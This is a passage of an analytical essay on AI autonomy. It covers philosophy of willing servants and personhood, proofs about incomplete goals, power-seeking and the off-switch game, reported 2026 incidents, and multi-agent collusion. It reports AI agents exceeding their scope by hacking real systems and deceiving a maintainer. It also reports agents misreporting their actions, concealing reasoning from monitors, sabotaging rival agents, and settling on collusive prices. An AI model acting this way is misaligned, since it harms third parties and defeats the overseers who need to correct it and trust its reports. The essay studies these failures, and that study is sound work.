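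The other reason is how they came to want it. Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships. He borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easy-going student, to make her a psychological double of the hard-working Ann. Beth now seems much less autonomous than Ann, even though their minds are alike, because someone else gave Beth her ambitions.

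Beth's case directly answers Petersen's duplicate, since it suggests that two identical minds can differ in how free they are. But the hypnotist overrode desires Beth already had, whereas an artificial servant never had any other desires. Petersen thinks people confuse the two cases. If a factory-made launderer and a naturally evolved one lived next door to each other, with the same thoughts and the same treatment, it would be hard to say what freedom the first lacked, though easy to criticise its maker's motives. Bales's argument from what the servant wants is stronger, because it applies to both launderers.

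That argument is also narrower than the title of his paper suggests. Petersen points out that people bred Labradors to enjoy fetching. Bales replies that Labradors also want many other things, and often want to keep fetching long after their owners have had enough. He accepts that an AI system could serve people to some extent and remain autonomous if it had enough other interests. Bales might therefore accept Petersen's launderer if it also liked chess and could give up laundry.

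Bales concludes that there are strong moral reasons against making willing servants, though he doesn't say that nothing could outweigh them. A defender of servitude can object that the servant is no worse off, because otherwise it would never have existed. Bales answers with the case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. He considers only whether to create such beings. If one already exists and wants only to serve, it is unclear what freeing it would involve.

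### Whether an autonomous machine must be ethical

In the Kantian sense of autonomy, a free machine would be nothing to fear, according to Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They think that AI researchers confuse autonomy with independence. A care robot that cooks its owner's cat for dinner is independent. To be autonomous it would have to act for reasons, and they argue that anything that acts for reasons must act ethically:

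1. An agent acts autonomously only if its reasons can explain what it does.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. An autonomous action therefore cannot be unethical.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which rests on the idea that a good reason for one person is a good reason for anyone in the same position. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. By that logic everyone should lie when it is convenient, but then nobody would believe anyone and the lie would fail, so the liar's reasons are self-defeating. Hooker and Kim think the rule still allows a lie to the police to protect Anne Frank's family, because the lie would avoid giving the family away even if everyone told it and the police believed nobody.

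They similarly derive a second principle, that an agent must not interfere with other agents' plans. Plans come with conditions, so a robot may pull a woman out of the path of a car if she meant to cross only when the road was clear.

The step from acting for reasons to acting well has three problems. First, reasons can explain an action without justifying it. Suppose a burglar broke in because he wanted the money and the window was open. Those reasons explain the burglary, but he does not have to believe that they would justify anyone else's, and unless he does, he has not contradicted himself.

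Some harmful rules also pass the test, such as the rule that whoever is strong enough to seize the spare computers should take them. If everyone followed it, the strongest machine would still get the computers, so its reasons for seizing them would hold. Hooker and Kim would say that the machine violates other agents' autonomy and so endorses the violation of its own. But the machine could consistently accept that it would lose if it were weaker. The autonomy principle also protects only beings that make plans, so it would protect the owner's cat only for the owner's sake and would not protect a stray.

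Finally, if an unethical action isn't really an action, a swindler does not act when he cheats someone, and it is hard to see how he could be to blame. Henry Sidgwick raised this problem for Kant in the nineteenth century. The same view would also rule out machine responsibility, since any wrong a system did would show that it had not been acting autonomously.

Engineers would also have a practical problem, because they would need to know the machine's true reason to apply the test. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance with many narrow rules, each allowing sirens on a non-urgent trip between two particular places at a particular time of day. Each rule passes because it applies so rarely that other drivers would never notice. The true reason, saving time, fails because drivers would start ignoring sirens if every ambulance used them to save time. A person can work out the reason by reading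 the ambulance's rules, but a neural network may contain no such rules.

Hooker and Kim do not claim that anyone can or should build a truly autonomous machine. The definition would not make building one any easier, because the builder would have to show that the machine was ethical before calling it autonomous.

### Personhood and blame

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would rather avoid this question. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson 2010) argues that people design, make and own robots, and that it is right that they do. By "slaves" she means owned servants that are not persons. She thinks it would be wrong to let people believe their robots are persons, or to build robots to which people would owe personhood.

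Some of Bryson's opponents recommend something close to this in practice. Bales would have developers either avoid creating systems with moral status or avoid making them willing servants, and Schwitzgebel and Garza would have developers avoid creating systems whose moral status is unclear. The best reply to Bryson is that developers may not be able to follow her advice because, as Bales notes, nobody understands well enough what gives a being moral status. A company could therefore build a being that has it without realising.

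Bryson has also objected to legal personhood for machines. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), she and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability. For example, a wholesaler could register its sales agent as a legal person with $500 in the bank. The agent could then take $40,000 in payments for rice that doesn't exist and pass the money to the wholesaler as a fee. The customers could sue the agent, but they would recover at most $500.

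Defenders of AI personhood can reply that a law could require every such agent to carry insurance, or require someone to accept liability for it in advance, as List suggests. The law could also make the agent liable without releasing its owner, just as an employee and an employer can both be liable for the same accident. Leibo and colleagues' bundle allows for this, because it can give an agent duties without taking any away from people.

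These replies handle compensation fairly well, but a bereaved family can receive an insurance payment without learning why someone died or who should have prevented it. The replies also weaken the case for personhood, because if a person or company has to back the agent anyway, the law can hold that person or company liable, as it usually does now. Personhood would be most useful for agents without owners, which are still rare or imaginary.

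The law in 2026 does not treat AI systems as persons. Salib and Goldstein write that under current law these systems have no rights or duties and are the property of whoever creates them. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Union never adopted the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. An AI agent that buys stock for a shop therefore cannot own the money it spends, and a wholesaler with an unpaid invoice has to sue the shop.

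## Does a set goal limit what a free system will do?

In law, a shop's purchasing agent is a tool for reaching a goal that its owner chose. Goals almost never cover everything an owner cares about, so the goal may not limit what the agent will do, and more freedom may let it do things the owner didn't ask for.

### One goal with different amounts of freedom

Suppose the shop has ten staff hours a day, of which *A* go to restocking shelves and *B* to serving customers. A day is worth √*A* + √*B* to the shopkeeper, so each extra hour on a job adds less than the one before. She tells a scheduling agent to keep the shelves full, so its goal counts only *A*. At the start *A* = 2 and *B* = 8, and the agent can move *k* hours from serving to restocking.

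| Hours moved (*k*) | Restocking (*A*) | Serving (*B*) | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving three hours improves the day because the shelves had been neglected. Moving three more cancels the improvement, and moving eight leaves nobody at the till. *A* rises throughout, so the agent scores highest on its own goal when the result is worst for the shopkeeper's. The rows differ only in what the agent is permitted to do, since its goal and starting point stay the same.

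Even a little freedom can do harm. If the shop had started with five hours on each job, moving one hour would have lowered the day's value slightly, from 4.47 to 4.45. To set a good limit on that freedom, the shopkeeper has to know how badly the shop needs what her goal counts compared with what it omits. The damage here is bounded because time spent serving customers can't fall below zero. If a day were worth log *A* + log *B*, its value would fall without bound as that time approached zero.

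### When an incomplete goal is bound to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot a goal that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score toward the maximum.

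If this process reaches a stable state, every attribute that the goal omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still give up a little of an omitted attribute to gain a little more of one that the goal includes, and the process would continue.

That might be bearable if the minimum were not too bad. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not bearable. Pick any level of value, however low. The robot will eventually bring the person down to that level or below, whichever attributes its goal counts, provided that:

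- the possible states worth at least any given amount form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad;
- at least one attribute that the goal omits can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns like the shop's, along with some technical assumptions, satisfy the condition about closed and bounded sets. If that condition fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete goal to the limit while the person's situation kept returning to a tolerable level.

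Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a program that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of posts and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and variety is costly to measure, so they tell the program to raise only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two of the four attributes they choose, though a better pair delays the fall.

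The theorem gives no time scale, and it assumes that the robot can keep trading one attribute for another while its goal never changes. A purchasing agent with a budget of $3,000 a week might run for years without doing serious damage. Limiting an agent's scope helps because it raises the lowest level an attribute can reach. If the shopkeeper requires at least four hours of service a day, the scheduling agent will stop at *A* = 6 and *B* = 4, and the day will be worth 4.45, more than at the start. But she can protect only what she has thought of, and the goal was incomplete partly because she didn't think of everything.

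One remedy is to make the robot hold constant everything its goal omits, so that any gain by its measure would be a real gain. In the shop, though, every hour is already in use, so the robot could change nothing. It is also hard to make a robot leave alone the many things that nobody has written down.

Another remedy is for the person to update the robot's goal at regular intervals, telling it to work on whatever matters most at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this helps if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between updates. The shopkeeper would have time to stop an agent after the third hour if it moved one hour a week, but not if it moved eight hours overnight. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work among several proposals for limiting how hard a system pursues a flawed goal.

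A goal can also do harm if it rewards the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines systems that earn a little reward for a step on the way to the real goal. Suppose a sales agent scores 100 points for closing a sale and 5 points for each day of negotiation, and needs 50 days after each sale to find another customer. It averages about 2 points a day if it closes sales promptly but 5 if it keeps negotiating with the same customer, so the highest-scoring agent never closes a sale.

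### Why different goals favour the same means

Changing the goal works only if the robot lets people change it. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a capable system would have a reason to resist, because it is less likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In his example, a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it had no instinct for survival.

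The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. He argued that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, including staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. He inferred that many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue these intermediate goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and ask which actions are best for most goals in a given environment.

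Suppose a robot is at a fork. The left path leads to one place where it can stay, and the right path leads to three. The robot's goal gives each place a different score, and the robot maximises its long-run average score, so it heads for the place with the highest. The four scores can be assigned in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the highest score on the right, so three-quarters of these goals send the robot down the path with more options. If the left path leads to being switched off, three-quarters of the goals lead the robot to avoid being switched off. With 99 places on the right, the figure would be 99%.

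Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. In Pac-Man, for example, most possible scoring rules make it best not to die immediately, although few of them resemble the game's real one. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

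The proof covers agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of imperfect ways of making decisions. In both proofs, "most" gives every rearrangement of the scores equal weight, which remains a difficulty because designers don't choose goals at random. They can try to choose one of the 6 assignments, out of 24, that favour the left path, though Turner and colleagues point out that such a goal may be hard to write.

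In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference on the grounds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, if a robot's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would make the person wait longer.

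Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random. In a single decision between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds three biases, toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward having more choices later. The bias toward more choices can work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Roulette offers more possible choices later, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

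Other philosophers have questioned further parts of Bostrom's argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, though Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

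Gallow and Turner and colleagues both find a bias toward keeping options open, so they agree more than their titles suggest. We can't use either argument to predict what a particular agent with a set goal will do, because people chose that goal for a reason. But Gallow's point about the effort needed to gain more options still applies. A purchasing agent that can only search, order and pay would gain little by seeking wider access, because it has no way to get it. If the agent can write programs and browse freely, getting extra access may take almost no effort. An agent also has more reason to try another route when the direct one is blocked. On this reasoning, agents should overstep most often when they have broad access and an obstacle in their way.

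### A system that gains by letting people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a system can have a reason to leave its off switch alone, provided it aims at what a person values and is unsure what that is.

Suppose a purchasing agent is considering an order of Christmas hampers. It estimates an 80% chance that the hampers would be worth $100 to the shopkeeper and a 20% chance that they would cost her $200. It can order them, drop the idea, or propose the order and let her stop it. Ordering is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = $40 on average, and dropping the idea is worth nothing. If the agent proposes the order, she will approve a good one and stop a bad one, so proposing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = $80.

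The same reasoning works in general. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person and E the average over the agent's uncertainty. Acting is worth E[*U*], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because a rational person allows the action only when *U* is positive. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be less than the average of either. The gain from waiting is therefore

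E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) ≥ 0,

and it is above zero whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. With the hampers it is $40, the expected loss that the shopkeeper would prevent.

This agent treats both her instructions and any decision to stop it as evidence of what she wants. The scheduling agent treated full shelves as all she wanted, so it would have treated her stopping it as only an obstacle.

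One way the result can fail is that people make mistakes. If the shopkeeper gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 80 − 120*e*, which is still better than ordering as long as *e* is below one-third. If the agent is instead 99% sure that the hampers are a good idea, ordering is worth $97 and waiting is worth 99 − 101*e*, so an error rate of 2% is enough for the agent to order without waiting for her answer. If the agent is completely certain, it will wait only if she never makes mistakes.

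Sometimes this is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But an agent with misplaced confidence would reason the same way about an adult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

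Asking must also cost nothing. If the shopkeeper is asleep and the hampers will sell out by morning, waiting could cost more than the $40 gain.

The system may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a program that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the program has these values:

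| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which program it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so always waiting is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and waits only when it has the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the assistant act without permission half the time, even though it has exactly the same goal as she does and she makes no mistakes.

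If the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing only a little communication, or giving her more information, sometimes makes it best for the assistant to ask her less often.

The most important condition is that the system and the person share a goal. A system with a different goal gains nothing from learning what the person wants, no matter how unsure it is. The game therefore describes a design worth aiming for, but finding out whether present agents stop and ask requires observing them.

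### Agents that overstepped in 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that human vigilance had narrowly prevented it in several cases.

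Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence in looking for a way to finish a hard task. It doesn't know when they recognised that they were dealing with the real world.

In another case, an OpenAI agent had the ordinary task of researching public spending on healthcare. On 18 June, when it was blocked from information needed for the task, it broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and gained access to three other government systems, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that hold individual claims. OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government.

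Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that the three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, worked out that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

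OpenAI found a similar weakness in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, and in September OpenAI cancelled its October launch. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on outside tools when that was unsafe and did not always report its actions accurately. It had also become less likely to give up on a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within scope. The argument about detours predicts this difficulty, because training a model to persist may also teach it to find a way around a refusal.

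A newer model can overstep much less than its predecessor. OpenAI ran a test modelled on the July incident, giving models impossible tasks in a setting where they could reach neighbouring servers. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) gives the results, which appear below with AISI's.

| Test | Model | How often it overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking challenge | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
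| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs (3%) |
| | Five other models | 0 of 44 runs |
| OpenAI's impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 3% of runs in one test and 56% in another, so a model has no single rate of overstepping. The AISI runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents used.

The fall from 56% to 0% suggests that capable models don't have to overstep. But a model that never oversteps in one test may still do so in another, as Sol's two results show.

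The evidence on GPT-6 Astra conflicts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stays within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But according to Mint, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, there could be fewer of them partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. This would not affect the 0% result if OpenAI counted Astra's actions.

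### Whether the test conditions explain the behaviour

One could object that people set these agents up to misbehave. AISI had switched off filters that block dangerous actions and had deliberately given the agents internet access. Some of its prompts wrongly suggested to the agents that no solution existed within the exercise, and it hadn't told them to leave real people alone. OpenAI says the models in the Hugging Face break-in also had reduced safeguards.

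*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying of the AISI tests, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, replies that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, although those developers have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent it. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

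Melanie Mitchell's reply is a strong objection to treating 10 runs in 122 as an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but it is weaker as an explanation of why they do. Removing a filter explains why nothing blocked an action, but not why the agent chose it. The Medicare case is also hard to explain this way, because the agent's task was to research public spending, and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

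The point about impossible tasks is stronger, since an agent with no permitted way to succeed must either fail or overstep. But AISI reports that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Obstacles are also a normal part of work, so an agent running a shop would need to stay safe when a website rejects its request, a password expires or a supplier runs out of rice.

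Unclear instructions probably explain some of the cases. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much apparent autonomy is "really just agents filling in the blanks we leave for them". In Anthropic's three incidents, the agents at first had a reasonable excuse, because the prompt had told them they were offline. Opus 4.7 no longer had that excuse once it recognised that it had reached a real target, but it continued.

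Clearer instructions would help, but they can't list everything an agent must leave alone. A human contractor hired to write a spending report would not need a warning against breaking into a government computer. If an agent needs that warning, its goal doesn't keep it within bounds. Even by the reply's account, good behaviour comes from filters, realistic tasks and explicit prohibitions, and hardly at all from the goal.

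The incidents support only part of the theory of instrumental goals. The agents sought access that would help with their current task, often after meeting an obstacle. The accounts don't show any agent gathering resources for unrelated future goals or resisting an attempt to switch it off. They also don't show that more capable models always overstep more, since GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test, while GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standard.

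### Measurements that would settle it

Most of these cases changed several conditions at once. A better experiment would keep the model and goal the same and vary the agent's scope, so that researchers could plot harm against freedom as in the shop example. They would also have to measure things the goal omits, such as damage to other people's systems, because a score for completing the task would keep rising as *A* did.

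The same experiment could test Melanie Mitchell's explanation by varying each condition separately. Researchers would give models solvable and impossible tasks, with and without filters, and with and without an explicit ban on leaving the scope. If overstepping almost disappeared when the task was solvable and the ban was clear, her explanation would be largely right. If it continued at a similar rate, the problem would lie in how models pursue goals.

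AISI's 122 runs are too few to reliably detect a fall from 6% to 3%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 750 independent runs under each of the two conditions, and the test would have to stay the same from one model to the next. OpenAI (2026) has already updated some of its alignment tests since releasing GPT-6 Astra and retested the model on the new versions.

Incident rates should also account for how often a model had the opportunity to overstep. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about one in 47,000, but most of those runs presumably gave the model no way to reach a real organisation. By recording every time an agent meets a limit it could get around, developers could estimate how often it oversteps when it has the chance.

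Test results also need to be compared with behavior in ordinary work, since a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test. Degioanni recommends observing agents through records they can't alter rather than relying on their own reports. If developers published such records for routine jobs like the spending research in Australia, outsiders could check whether a model that stayed within its scope in a test also does so in ordinary use.

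## What changes when systems act together

An agent that stays within its scope can still do damage if the agents around it behave the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents submitted jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Retrying makes sense for a single agent, but when all of them did it, hardly any jobs ran, which no principal would want.

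### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the work, defines miscoordination as agents failing to cooperate although they share a goal, and conflict as their failing to cooperate because their goals differ. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, for instance between sellers who are supposed to compete. The flooded queue was partly miscoordination and partly conflict, since each agent wanted its own jobs done but all would have gained from taking turns.

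Anthropic also isolated miscoordination more clearly in an experiment where groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models in only 17% to 36%. When a group chose wrongly, its agents, like people on committees, had either kept their private facts to themselves or not pressed them once the others seemed to agree.

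In a study of conflict, researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other two. Each copy soon took the others for saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their code as someone else's. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. With two older models, most runs ended by force or were never resolved. The instructions were incompatible, so no agent could have satisfied everyone, but any of them could have stopped and asked a person which language to use.

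Agents built on one model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their piece of a project the same name. That was only a nuisance, but the same tendency could turn a small error into a large one. If the purchasing agents of a town's 300 shops all run on the same model and misjudge a wholesaler in the same way, the whole town may run out of rice, whereas one shopkeeper's mistake would affect only her own shop.

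### Why two shops might keep prices high

Economists were studying collusion between sellers long before software set any prices. Suppose two shops on one street sell slightly different brands of rice, pay $1 a bag for it and set their prices each morning without talking to each other. In a model market that many researchers now use, if 100 shoppers pass each day and the shops charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first shop sells

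*q*₁ = 100 × exp(8 − 4*p*₁) ÷ [exp(8 − 4*p*₁) + exp(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1]

bags, where exp(*x*) means the number *e* raised to the power *x*, and the 1 stands for shoppers who buy nothing. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gives the two prices that matter. The competitive price, from which neither shop can gain by moving alone, is about $1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both shops would charge, is about $1.93. The formula then gives these daily profits:

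| Prices | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| First cuts to $1.66, second stays at $1.93 | $41.20 | $20.00 |
| First charges $1.93, second charges $1.47 | $11.80 | $36.80 |

Both shops do better at $1.93 than at $1.47, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If they met only once, the temptation would win. Because they meet every day, each can punish a cut. Suppose both charge $1.93 until one of them cuts its price, and after that both charge $1.47 for good. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Keeping the price up is worth 33.7/(1 − *δ*), while cutting it is worth 41.2 today plus 22.3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) afterwards. So high prices hold if

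*δ* > (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.4.

A shop that reprices daily values a dollar tomorrow almost as much as a dollar today, so it easily meets the condition for collusion. Collusion is harder with more sellers, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from all the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version of this market with four sellers, for which the same calculation requires *δ* to exceed about 0.56.

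This argument proves only that high prices can last once sellers have reached them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory does not predict which of the many possible outcomes a given learning process will reach. Two programs that can't communicate would have to arrive at a high price by chance, whereas two shopkeepers could talk and agree on one.

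### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and three co-authors (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would do so. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with one number, *Q*, for each price it could charge in each situation. The situation here is the set of prices that the sellers charged in the last round, and *Q* estimates the total future profit from charging a given price in it. After each round the program updates the number for the price it has just charged:

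new *Q* = (1 − *w*) × old *Q* + *w* × (profit this round + *δ* × best *Q* in the new situation)

The weight *w* sets how fast the program learns. Suppose *w* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95, and the program's current estimate for a price of $1.90 is 300. It charges $1.90 and earns $34, and the highest estimate in the next situation is 320. The new estimate for $1.90 is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (34 + 0.95 × 320), or about 306, so the program becomes slightly more likely to charge $1.90 the next time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time.

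The rule does not mention cooperating with a rival, yet pairs of these programs settled on high prices. They captured roughly 70% to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, equivalent to prices of about $1.70 to $1.80 in the two-shop market. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both raised their prices back up. Lee describes this pattern of punishment and return as the signature of tacit collusion. The programs had learned something like the threat in the shopkeepers' game, though milder and temporary.

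Some economists doubt that programs like these really collude. A program that stops experimenting too early can get stuck at a high price because it has not learned that a lower one earns more. In this experiment the programs punished price cuts, which is evidence against that explanation, but the results depend on how a program explores and on other settings. Other learning rules behave differently. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in every pairing, including each with itself, in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended near the competitive price. One method, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself.

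Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in places where two stations were each other's only local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had just been better at finding a profitable price, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the gain came from how the programs interacted. Assad and colleagues had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations priced. They also could not look inside the programs to see whether the programs punished price cuts.

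### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long training in the market where they will work, which limits their use. A language model can start setting prices as soon as someone writes it an instruction. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set the prices for each seller in the two-seller market. According to Garra, each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate.

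Researchers tested two instructions that both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that it should avoid anything that might undermine profitability, while the other encouraged it to explore and mentioned that undercutting a competitor brings more sales. The researchers ran each instruction 21 times for 300 rounds, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. With the first instruction, profits came close to the monopoly level. Neither instruction mentioned collusion, and agents given the first one already wrote in their notes that lower prices bring more sales, so the difference in results came from emphasis.

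In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war. To test whether that concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a passage expressing concern about a price war, and let the runs continue. Prices went up. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does.

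Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tried three remedies. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem, so a shopkeeper probably needs to do more than tell her pricing agent not to collude. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further.

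Banning messages between agents would not be enough either. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because competing shops with the same costs can also end up charging the same price.

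### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments used identical sellers, whereas real shops buy different software and give it different instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, using open-source language models:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
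| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

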